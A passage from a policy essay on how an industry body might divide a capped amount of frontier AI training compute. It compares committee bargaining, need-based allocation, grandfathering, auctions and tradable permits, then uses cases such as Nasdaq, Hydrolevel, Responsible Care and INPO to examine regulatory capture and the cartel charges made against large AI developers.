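| Developer | Used last year (10^27 FLOP) | Requests for next year (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 |
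| D, a newcomer | 0 | 0.5 |

The requests total 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 50% more than the cap. D wants about as much as Fenwick did. Depending on how the body divides the cap, D could get nothing or twice what it needs.

### Airline committees that had to agree

In the late 1960s aircraft often circled for a long time above the busiest American airports because they landed on a first-come, first-served basis. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with the High Density Rule, which took effect at five airports in April 1969, according to the FTC. The rule limited the number of slots, each of which allows one take-off or landing in a given hour. Ball (2007) writes that the limit at LaGuardia in New York was 68 slots an hour between 6 a.m. and midnight. Six were for private, military and charter flights, which left 62 for commercial airlines.

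The FAA let the airlines divide the slots among themselves. Each airport had a committee of all the airlines permitted to serve it. The committee met under an antitrust exemption and could adopt an allocation only by unanimous vote. If any airline refused to agree, the FAA would allocate the slots itself, but nobody knew how. The committees still reached agreement every six months for about ten years.

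The allocation such a committee agrees on depends largely on what its members expect to happen if they deadlock. Suppose two airlines share 20 slots, and the larger one used 14 of them last year. If a deadlock would leave both with what they had, the larger airline will refuse anything below 14. If the FAA would split the slots equally, the smaller airline will refuse anything below 10. It doesn't matter which airline could earn more from an extra slot, because neither can pay the other to accept fewer. In practice, the airlines could only guess what the FAA would do, so they had a reason to compromise.

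After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled their routes, began to worry that the committees allocating airport slots could keep out new competitors. It commissioned a study from three economists, Grether, Isaac and Plott. *Alternative Methods of Allocating Airport Slots* (1979) concluded that the committees were inadequate by almost every measure of economic efficiency. A journal article, *The Allocation of Landing Rights by Unanimity Among Competitors* (1981), followed.

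*Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) describes the laboratory experiments that provided part of the economists' evidence. The participants were mostly adults, preferably with ties to the aerospace industry, such as aeronautical engineers. They sat on mock committees and divided slots by unanimous agreement. The economists used a scaled-down estimate of demand at Washington National Airport to make slots very valuable to some participants and nearly worthless to others. Some committees made several decisions in a row, as the real committees did.

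The economists ran committees with identical slot values but different rules for a deadlock, and found that the allocations changed with the rule but depended little on the slots' value. Participants were under great pressure to share equally, and one with a large share had trouble keeping it unless the deadlock rule protected that share. Large airlines usually shrank when they should have grown, and inefficient airlines never left the airport, as they should have. Separate committees also coordinated badly across airports, which matters because a take-off slot in Chicago may be useless without a landing slot in Washington.

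Newcomers could get slots despite the veto, which the Board had feared would shut them out. *Airport Access Problems* (Koran and Ogur 1983), a study by FTC staff, explains that a new airline could expect at least a few slots if the FAA had to decide, so the established airlines might offer it a few rather than risk an FAA decision. But a newcomer got slots whether or not it would use them well.

Plott admits that the experiments taught specialists very little, since game theory already predicted the results. He and his colleagues ran them to convince officials and airlines that distrusted theory. The experiments support the argument about deadlocks well, but they can't show how much the real committees cost passengers. The FAA, which opposed a market in slots, paid another group for experiments that it hoped would contradict the findings. Plott dismisses the FAA's experiments as uncontrolled,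 though he was defending his own proposal.

If the four developers sat on such a committee, equal shares would be 0.75 × 10^27 FLOP each. D needs only 0.5, so the other three could have about 0.83 each. If the statute said that a deadlock left everyone with last year's compute, however, A, B and C could insist on their 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which would use up the cap and leave nothing for D. If the statute instead forbade all large training runs until the committee agreed, D would benefit, because it has no customers waiting for its next model and could hold out longest. Legislators who left the division to a committee would therefore still largely decide it when they wrote the deadlock clause.

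### Trade associations that recommend radio frequencies

A body could avoid this bargaining by having a specialist assess each application separately. The FCC, the US communications regulator, does this for private two-way radio, which taxi firms, factories and fire departments use. An applicant usually goes through a frequency coordinator, in many cases a trade association that the FCC has certified:

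1. The applicant tells the coordinator where its transmitters will be and how powerful they are, and pays a fee.
2. The coordinator checks which frequencies other users nearby already have.
3. It recommends the frequency that should cause the least interference.
4. The FCC receives the recommendation and decides whether to issue the licence.

In 1986 the FCC certified associations as frequency coordinators for each type of radio service. It considered whether an association had the engineering skill and could do the work nationwide. For many frequencies an applicant could use only one coordinator, even if it competed with that association's members. A taxi firm in this position had to describe its plans to its rivals' association and pay whatever fee the association charged.

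The FCC later made coordinators compete. Its *Private Land Mobile Radio Services* (1997) merged twenty services into two pools, one for public safety and one for business. The FCC (2000) later recounted that allowing several coordinators in the business pool ended their exclusive territories. An applicant that distrusted one coordinator could then go to another.

The FCC eventually opened the 800 and 900 MHz bands to competition too. According to Urgent Communications' *ITA supports FCC action to open up 800MHz/900MHz bands*, coordinators there must tell one another about each recommendation within 24 hours, so that two of them don't unknowingly recommend conflicting frequencies. ITA, a coordinator that stood to win customers from the change, welcomed it and made the plausible claim that competition lowers costs.

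Coordinators still lobbied for their members despite competition. RCR Wireless News' *PCIA in the Middle of Coordination Disputes* describes one dispute from the late 1990s. PCIA, a coordinator, objected to a plan by Delmarva/Atlantic to share frequencies that other users held exclusively. PCIA pointed out that the utilities' own association was arguing at the time that utilities could not share frequencies with anyone else.

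Radio coordinators have an easier job than a compute coordinator would. Two taxi firms 200 miles apart can use the same channel, so a good engineer can often fit in another user. Under a compute cap, any compute that applicant A uses is unavailable to applicant D, however far apart they are. An engineer could check whether D's model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but would have no technical reason to prefer D's run to C's.

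The 24-hour notice would still be useful, because it could give competing private verifiers the shared tally they would need under a cap. But the last of the compute would then go to whoever applied first, so developers would rush to submit half-finished applications each January.

### Addresses for those who can show a need

Internet registries ask applicants to prove how much they need. Every device that connects directly to the internet needs a numerical address, and the older system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion (2^32) addresses. Five regional registries allocate these to network operators, which are also the registries' members and elect their boards. An operator describes the network it plans to build and receives enough addresses for it.

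Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their requests. Suppose the compute body scaled down all four requests by the same proportion to fit the cap. Each developer would get two-thirds of what it asked for, so D would get 0.33 × 10^27 FLOP. If D asked for 2 instead of 0.5, the requests would total 6, and each developer would get half of its request. D would get 1.0, twice what it needs, while A's share would fall from 1.33 to 1.0 and B's and C's from 0.67 to 0.5 each. The other three would soon learn to exaggerate too. If all four multiplied their honest requests by ten, they would get the same shares as if they had all been honest, and the body would have learned nothing about what anyone needed.

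A registry therefore has to examine each plan and may have to check years later whether the operator followed it. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), the registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, nearly collapsed in a dispute over such a check.

AFRINIC had already suffered from internal corruption, including the misappropriation of addresses. The larger dispute concerns about 6.2 million addresses that it allocated to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. According to CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa’s 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*, an opinion piece that sides with AFRINIC, the registry's standard contract provides that addresses are not property, that a member may use them only as far as it can demonstrate a need, and that a member that breaks the contract may have to return them. AFRINIC accused Cloud Innovation of breaking its contract and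 tried to reclaim the addresses. Cloud Innovation disputes AFRINIC's account, and the two have been in court in Mauritius for years.

In 2021 the litigation froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. That year its North American counterpart, ARIN, reported that most of the 6.2 million addresses were in use outside Africa. Cloud Innovation's side also contests that finding. AFRINIC had no functioning board after 2022, and the Supreme Court of Mauritius put a receiver in charge. The receiver arranged an election for June 2025, but the election committee suspended the vote and later annulled it. According to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*, proxy votes were allegedly cast in some members' names without their knowledge.

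Cloud Innovation then asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC and move its work to another organisation. Members managed to elect eight directors in September 2025, according to Moyo's *AFRINIC elects new board after years of turmoil* (2025), though some people questioned the vetting of candidates. The new board began reviewing the registry's bylaws. CircleID's *Registry Under Siege*, another piece sympathetic to AFRINIC, says that a group called the Number Resource Society was meanwhile asking members to sign powers of attorney that would let the group represent them in registry disputes.

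In May 2026 the court let ICANN, which coordinates the global address system, join the case. The court has only agreed to hear ICANN's arguments, although CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* treats the decision as a turning point. The court also temporarily barred Cloud Innovation from falsely claiming that it had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. It does not appear to have decided the request to dissolve AFRINIC, but the registry is working again. Its members met in Cape Town in November 2026 to discuss address policy and compliance, according to ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*.

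This dispute was worth pursuing because addresses were scarce. At an assumed market price of $20 each, 6.2 million addresses would be worth $124 million, enough to fund extensive litigation by either side. A registry that allocates addresses by need has to defend every decision against people who could sell the addresses.

A compute body would have less need to take back what it allocates than an internet address registry, because a training licence ends with the run and unused compute can lapse, while an address lasts indefinitely and has to be recovered from a member that misuses it. But the body would still need protection from a member that tried to paralyse it through the courts. AFRINIC, Africa's address registry, is a private company under Mauritian law, and ICANN needed a judge's permission even to take part in the case. Congress should let the supervisor take over the register of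 licences immediately if the industry body loses its board or its bank account.

### Keeping last year's share

Past use is much easier to prove than future need. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the FAA cut flights at 22 airports, by as much as 67 percent in the busiest hours. It allocated the remaining slots itself, roughly in proportion to each airline's schedule before the strike. As capacity recovered, the FAA held lotteries for the restored slots and gave some priority to new airlines.

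Under this method, A would get 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, B would get 1 × 10^27, C would get 0.5 × 10^27, and D would get nothing. The established developers would keep the compute they had, but A and C couldn't grow. D couldn't start, however safe or useful its model would be.

Grandfathering also encourages waste. NERA's *Study to assess the effects of different slot allocation schemes* describes the European rule, under which an airline keeps its slots if it uses them at least 80 percent of the time. An airline may then fly a nearly empty plane to avoid losing a slot to a rival. Developers would have the same reason to start training runs they didn't need, even though the cap is meant to limit training. A legislator can avoid some of this by basing shares on a year before anybody proposed the cap, but those shares become more outdated every year.

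The airlines could soften the effect by trading slots, but at first they could only swap them, which did little for a new airline with nothing to offer. For six weeks in 1982, the FAA let airlines buy and sell slots for cash, and more than 190 were sold. Koran and Ogur found that most participants were small airlines. People Express, a new low-fare carrier that had lost slots at its Newark base, bought 12 there. In most sales, though, a commuter airline sold to a larger carrier. The FAA then closed the market, citing opposition from airlines, airports and public officials.

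Koran and Ogur estimated what the ban on selling slots cost at St. Louis, where the FAA had restricted arrivals during seven hours of the day. The flights that airlines had to cancel were worth about $61,000 a day. If the airlines could have traded slots, they would have cancelled less valuable flights, worth about $47,000, so the ban wasted about $14,000 a day. The estimate assumes that passengers care a great deal about when they arrive, and the loss would be smaller if many were happy to take a later flight.

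By 1982 the committees were deadlocking, and by 1984 the airlines wanted to replace them. From April 1986 a new rule let airlines keep the slots they held and sell them to one another, though they could lose any they didn't use. The rule gave established airlines a valuable asset for free. Newcomers could now buy slots, but they had to buy them from their competitors.

### Selling to the highest bidders

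Grether, Isaac and Plott had recommended regular auctions instead, followed by resale. Bidders would submit sealed bids, and every winner would pay the amount of the highest losing bid. In their experiments, speculation did not get out of control, despite predictions in the trade press, and large airlines could not dictate the price. In their 1979 report, they expected efficiency "near 100 percent", meaning that almost all the slots would go to the bidders that valued them most.

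The compute body could divide its cap into six blocks of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose each block is worth the following to each developer, in millions of dollars of profit after paying for chips and staff:

| Developer | First block | Second block | Third block | Fourth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 700 | 500 | 200 |
| B | 600 | 300 | – | – |
| C | 400 | 250 | – | – |
| D | 800 | – | – | – |

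If everyone bids honestly, the six highest bids, in millions of dollars, are 900, 800, 700, 600, 500 and 400. A wins three blocks, and B, C and D win one each. The highest losing bid is B's 300, so each block costs $300 million and the auction raises $1.8 billion.

Past use would have given A three blocks, B two and C one. The only difference is that B's second block, worth $300 million to B, goes to D, which values it at $800 million. The total value rises from $3.4 billion to $3.9 billion, so grandfathering without sales was about 87 percent efficient. If the body allocated the blocks by past use but allowed sales, D could buy that block from B, say for $550 million. The compute would end up in the same hands as after the auction, but the money would not:

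| Gain, in $ million | Past use, no sales | Past use, D buys from B | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 2,100 | 1,200 |
| B | 900 | 1,150 | 300 |
| C | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Public | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Total | 3,400 | 3,900 | 3,900 |

An auction is best for D and the public, while dividing the input by past use and allowing sales is best for A, B and C. An industry body that A, B and C controlled would therefore probably choose the second method, and could truthfully defend it as fully efficient.

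That defence also assumes that B is willing to sell. If B expects to lose $600 million of business once D has a competing model, it will want at least $900 million for its spare block, more than D can pay. A and C may also want more than D can pay. In the auction, A, B and C could shut D out only by winning all six blocks, which would require bids of more than $800 million each. A limit on how many blocks one developer may buy would make that even harder.

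Auctions favor applicants with high expected profits and access to money, so a university with a useful but unprofitable project would lose. A careless developer may also be able to bid more because it spends less on safeguards, so the body should auction compute only among developers that have passed its safety review. Selling compute in small blocks creates another problem, because A may want all four blocks for a single model and have no use for three. Koran and Ogur noted a similar difficulty with airport slots, since an airline needs a slot at both ends of a route. The body could accept bids for packages of blocks, but finding the best combination of winners is then more complicated.

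The auction would also need a rule for spending the money it raises. The Cotton Control Board used its levy to support unemployed workers, and Grether, Isaac and Plott wanted to spend slot revenue on more airport capacity. The compute body shouldn't keep the proceeds, because it would then profit from tightening the cap.

### Tradable compute permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph proposes a system modeled on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used, and could buy them at auction or trade them. The regulator would audit runs at random, with higher penalties for repeated or serious breaches. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and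 testing facilities in poorer countries.

Christoph also wants safer developers to need fewer permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 4 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, and for 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 1.5. At the auction price in the example, the extra permits would cost $210 million, so developers would have a strong financial reason to improve their safeguards.

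Developers would have an equally strong reason to pressure the evaluators. The multiplier could also undermine the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 3 × 10^27 FLOP would allow 3.75 × 10^27 FLOP of actual training. That might be acceptable if the evaluators could measure risk well, but before training they would have only a forecast and a description of the safeguards.

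Christoph concedes that compute is not itself a harm and that developers might split up their training runs to avoid the rules. He also notes that the European carbon market started with too many permits and that their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47 percent. Some of that fall must be due to other policies, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, so it doesn't show the effect of the permits alone.

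Carbon is also more stable to cap than compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year will warm the planet as much as a tonne emitted now, but if training methods improve sixfold a year, the regulator would have to cut the compute cap to a sixth of its size every year to hold capabilities steady. Developers that had paid for permits would fight each cut.

Trading raises a more basic difficulty for a safety scheme. Regulators can let factories trade carbon permits freely because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it. But if danger depends on how much compute goes into one model, it matters who ends up with the permits. Applicant A could buy all six blocks and train a single model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, twice what it used in all of last year, without breaking the cap. Tradable permits would therefore need a separate limit on each training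 run, and they would have to expire every year so that nobody could save them up for one very large model.

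## Checking whether the body serves the public or its members

If developers A, B and C controlled the licensing body, they could be too strict with outsiders, refusing D a license so that they could keep customers from it. They could also be too lenient with one another, approving training runs that endanger people outside the industry. Critics call both capture, but the evidence for each looks different. The number of refusals alone is hard to interpret, because many refusals might protect the public or only the members' sales, and few might mean that applicants were careful or that inspectors checked little.

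### One limit on output, two opposite mistakes

Suppose a few firms make the same product, and a body they control sets a limit on total output, *Q*. Customers will pay 100 − *Q* for each unit. Each unit costs 20 to make and does damage worth *h* to people who neither make it nor buy it. The members' joint profit is:

profit = (100 − *Q*) × *Q* − 20 × *Q* = 80*Q* − *Q*²

This peaks at *Q* = 40, where the price is 60 and the members earn a total of 1,600. The formula leaves out the damage because other people bear it, so the body chooses 40 however harmful the product is.

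Society benefits from another unit as long as the price customers would pay covers both the cost and the damage. The best output is therefore 80 − *h*, and the loss from producing any other amount is half the square of the difference. Without a limit, competition would push the price down to 20 and output up to 80.

| Damage per unit | Best output | The body permits | Loss under the body | Loss with no limit |
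|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 40, which is 30 too few | 450 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | 40, which is 20 too many | 200 | 1,800 |

When the damage is 10, the selfish body is much worse for society than free competition, and when it is 20, the two are equally bad. When the damage is 60, the body permits twice as much as it should, but society is still far better off than under free competition. So proving that an AI body behaves like a cartel doesn't prove that the public would be better off without it. That depends on how dangerous the models are, which is what the two sides disagree about.

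The model treats every unit as equally harmful, which isn't true of training runs. It also assumes that members never cheat on the limit, that nobody else can supply the product, and that a disaster doesn't harm the members. In practice, a serious accident at one developer could lead to lawsuits against all of them and new laws that bind them all. A real licensing body also judges applications one at a time, so it can make both mistakes in the same week, refusing Fenwick because of a weak lock at Holt's data centre while ignoring an equally weak lock at a member's.

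### Why lax enforcement pays

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms organise because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while their many customers each lose too little to do the same. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use that power to keep out new firms.

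Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with his article. A commentary in ProMarket says that he overclaimed, and he surely did, since manufacturers have fought many of the pollution rules that bind them. A milder version of his theory holds up better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's argument that even rules with real safety benefits can weaken competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised the cost of compliance.

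Members of a self-regulatory body may also enforce its rules weakly to keep their fees high. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a body that decides how often to investigate its members for cheating customers and how heavily to punish them. In the model, the body investigates less often than customers would like, because rare investigations keep fees high.

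In a simplified example, a broker holds $100 of a customer's money and charges a fee. If the broker steals the money, it keeps both the $100 and the fee if nobody investigates, and loses both if somebody does. When the chance of an investigation is 50 percent, honesty pays only if the fee is at least $100, because a broker that charges less has too little to lose. When the chance is 80 percent, a fee of $25 is enough. Customers who understand this won't trust a broker that charges less than the minimum, so competition can't push fees below it. The body raises that minimum by investigating less.

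In the same model, the threat of government enforcement makes the body stricter, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. A designer can therefore expect the body's standards to follow what the supervisor would actually do rather than what the statute allows it to do. A laboratory experiment, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, supports the theory. Self-regulation gave the members market power, and government oversight removed most of it even when the government was the less efficient investigator.

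Investigations by the body can also do harm. A later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), shows that investigations may replace the reputational penalty that customers would otherwise impose on a cheat, leaving members better off and customers worse off. A bank that buys a certified AI model may likewise stop asking its own questions about it. The victims in both papers are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not the developer's customers, so they have even less influence over the developer.

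### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

The best-documented failure of a brokers' body happened at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers posted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and earned the difference, called the spread. They quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest possible spread was 12.5 cents.

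*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks from 1991 with 100 similar stocks on the older exchanges. Prices ending in odd eighths (one, three, five or seven eighths) were common on the older exchanges, but dealers almost never used them for 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the narrowest spread is 25 cents instead of 12.5, and an investor who buys and later sells 1,000 shares pays $250 instead of $125.

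Christie and Schultz could not prove that the dealers had agreed to do this, but they tested innocent explanations, such as differences in trading activity, and none explained the pattern. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a second paper that year, Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly started using odd eighths on 27 May, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. It is hard to think of a technical reason for the change on that day.

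In August 1996 the SEC published its own finding that the NASD had known about the pricing habit since 1990 and had done little about it. The SEC also found that the NASD had been slow to discipline dealers who reported trades late or refused to honour their posted prices. The NASD had acted much more energetically against small firms whose trading through an automatic system for small orders cost the dealers money, and it had held some of those firms' membership applications to standards that were not in its rules. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement.

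The NASD was both too lenient with its members and too strict with outsiders. The SEC had held strong powers over it since 1975, but two academics were the first to expose the problem, using a year of public price data.

FINRA still faces charges of leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA can now label high-risk brokers as "restricted" to warn investors, but gave no firm that label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, using public records of complaints and penalties, counted at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokers. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, is a more credible critic. He says its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay millions now and then than pay for full compliance.

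### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time the society's case reached the Supreme Court. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small rival, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a version that cut off the fuel after a short delay.

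John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues drafted a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. The subcommittee's chairman, who had helped word the question, wrote the answer. It went out on the society's letterhead and warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the letter to customers as proof that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

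Hydrolevel complained to the society, which sent the matter back to the same subcommittee. James, by then its chairman, stepped aside from the discussion but helped draft a key sentence of the reply, which repeated the warning. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for scrap value. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the society was liable under antitrust law, even though it had gained nothing, because it was in the best position to stop its volunteers from misusing its name.

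Hydrolevel was harmed even though nobody refused it anything. Similarly, an engineer from a rival developer could ask an AI body whether a training method that only Fenwick uses meets the body's security standard, and a cautious answer might be enough to frighten Fenwick's investors. A count of refused licences would miss this kind of harm, so the body should also publish its interpretations of its own rules, with the name of whoever asked for each one.

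### The chemical industry's promise

After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, members had to promise to follow codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. The association did not at first have outsiders check whether members kept this promise, and it expelled nobody for breaking it.

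In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the programme's members with other chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that roughly 3,600 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly after joining than firms outside it.

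Members differ from non-members in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the programme slowed its members down. But in a later study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for those differences and estimated that Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants. This is probably because heavily polluting firms gain the most from the reputation that membership brings and lose nothing by ignoring the programme's rules.

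The closest AI equivalents to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, are the White House accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, since neither has any penalties so far. A body that licensed compute could impose a serious penalty by refusing to license a member's next training run, but Responsible Care suggests that members of a voluntary scheme would rarely choose to give it that power.

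### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The favorite example among supporters of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American power companies founded in December 1979. In March of that year, a small cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had led to a partial meltdown. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece urging AI companies to copy the institute. One company's failure had hurt the whole industry, and another accident might have destroyed it.

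INPO sends teams of experienced operators to each plant roughly every two years. They watch the staff at work, grade the plant and report the results privately to its managers. At an annual meeting, the chief executives of all the companies learn how the plants compare, which embarrasses those whose plants rank lowest. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades when setting premiums. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once. Better equipment and tougher federal rules must account for some of that improvement, and because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare with.

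The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised its management for years with little result, and the company took the problem seriously only after the government shut the reactors. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing report, and the chief executive soon retired.

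Several conditions made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work. Each power company feared an accident at any other company's plant. Most had local monopolies in 1979, so they could help a neighbour run its plant better without losing customers. The plants were similar enough to compare, and a federal agency could close any of them. INPO never decided who could build or run a reactor, so its record supports peer inspection but offers little evidence about peer licensing.

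Frontier developers share some of that common fear, as the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face showed. But they compete for the same customers, and a developer that taught a rival to train more safely might also teach it to train better. The United States also has no agency with clear power to stop a dangerous training run. INPO kept working after some states opened electricity to competition in the 1990s, so a body that already has good habits may survive rivalry among its members, but a new AI body would have to start without those habits.

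### A dozen members who own parts of each other

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could do much to help or harm any other particular member. In an AI body with about a dozen members, the firms would be much more closely tied to one another. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and has a share of its revenue until 2030, while a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. AI Central is a newsletter, so the exact figures need checking, but nobody disputes that the cloud companies have large stakes in the developers they supply.

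These ties could bias a vote in either direction. If a refusal cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, Microsoft would lose $2.7 billion, so its representative would have good reason to approve OpenAI's run. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so refusing Anthropic's application would cost Google a sale but slow a rival. A rule that bars only direct competitors from judging an application would not cover investors, suppliers and large customers. Extending the rule to them would exclude every member from most cases, because the body has so few members.

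The same problem affects outside evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* complains that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This contract deserves more attention than the marriage, because an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client would find it very hard to tell that client to stop a training run.

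### Cartel, moat, or neither

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the best-known attack on the large developers in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the companies asking to write them "a cartel by any other name". He gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC officially recognised three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for anybody to be allowed to sell and repair.

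Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised several more rating agencies in between, which then merged, but his main point holds. The SEC protected the agencies it had already recognised by not publishing how others could qualify, and those agencies went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage securities. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez told an investment summit in Toronto that the solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry. He is therefore not proposing self-regulation by a wider group of companies either.

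In September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of all such subscribers. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his rivals endorsed it within the day, the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies have kept releasing models since.

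Other critics worry less about a secret deal than about rules that only established firms can afford to follow. AI Central makes this case against the White House accord. The signatories promised controls that they largely had already, and according to the text, these may later become law. If that happens, six companies will have drafted rules that they already meet, while makers of open-weight models would have to build the same controls from scratch.

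David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar charge after Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Amodei wanted compulsory audits, evaluators inside each developer and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He also suggested letting the government block training as well as releases, which goes beyond the product approval he proposed in June. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. In July he had seen merit in Hassabis's industry body.

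The usual reply is that frontier training already costs too much for small firms, so a licence would exclude nobody who could otherwise compete. Whether that is right depends largely on the threshold. Suppose an application, with its security plan and safety case, costs $10 million however large the run is:

| Training run | Chip rental at $2 an hour | Added by the licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 71% |
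| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 7% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $696 million | 1.4% |

The licence would hardly affect Fenwick's costs, but it would nearly double the bill for a firm at 10^25 FLOP. Sacks was worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt nearly all of them.

The reply gets weaker over time, though. If training methods improve sixfold a year, then in two years Fenwick's model will cost about $19 million to train. Once the body had lowered its threshold to match, its $10 million application would add more than half to that cost. Today's cost barrier would disappear on its own, and the licence would replace it with a new one. The reply also doesn't address refusals. Three rivals who don't want a newcomer to have a licence could still block it, even if it can easily afford to apply.

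Everybody in this argument has money at stake. Cohere competes with the companies it criticizes, and the large developers worry about cheap open-weight rivals. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla estimate that these rivals trail the best closed American models by just over four months. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the developers' fears about safety are "very genuinely held" but that their businesses are also vulnerable. That seems right, so a designer has to make the scheme safe even when it is run by people who sincerely believe that their rivals are dangerous, rather than try to settle the matter by working out who is sincere.

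### Remedies, and how well they have worked

Nearly every proposal begins with independent directors, but the evidence that they work is rather thin. FINRA still faces complaints of leniency even though half its board is made up of public directors. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn of "composition drift", in which public directors acquire new interests and the board slowly comes to think like the industry. They propose separating the funding instead, so that no money from AI companies pays for writing the standards. Industry would fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations.

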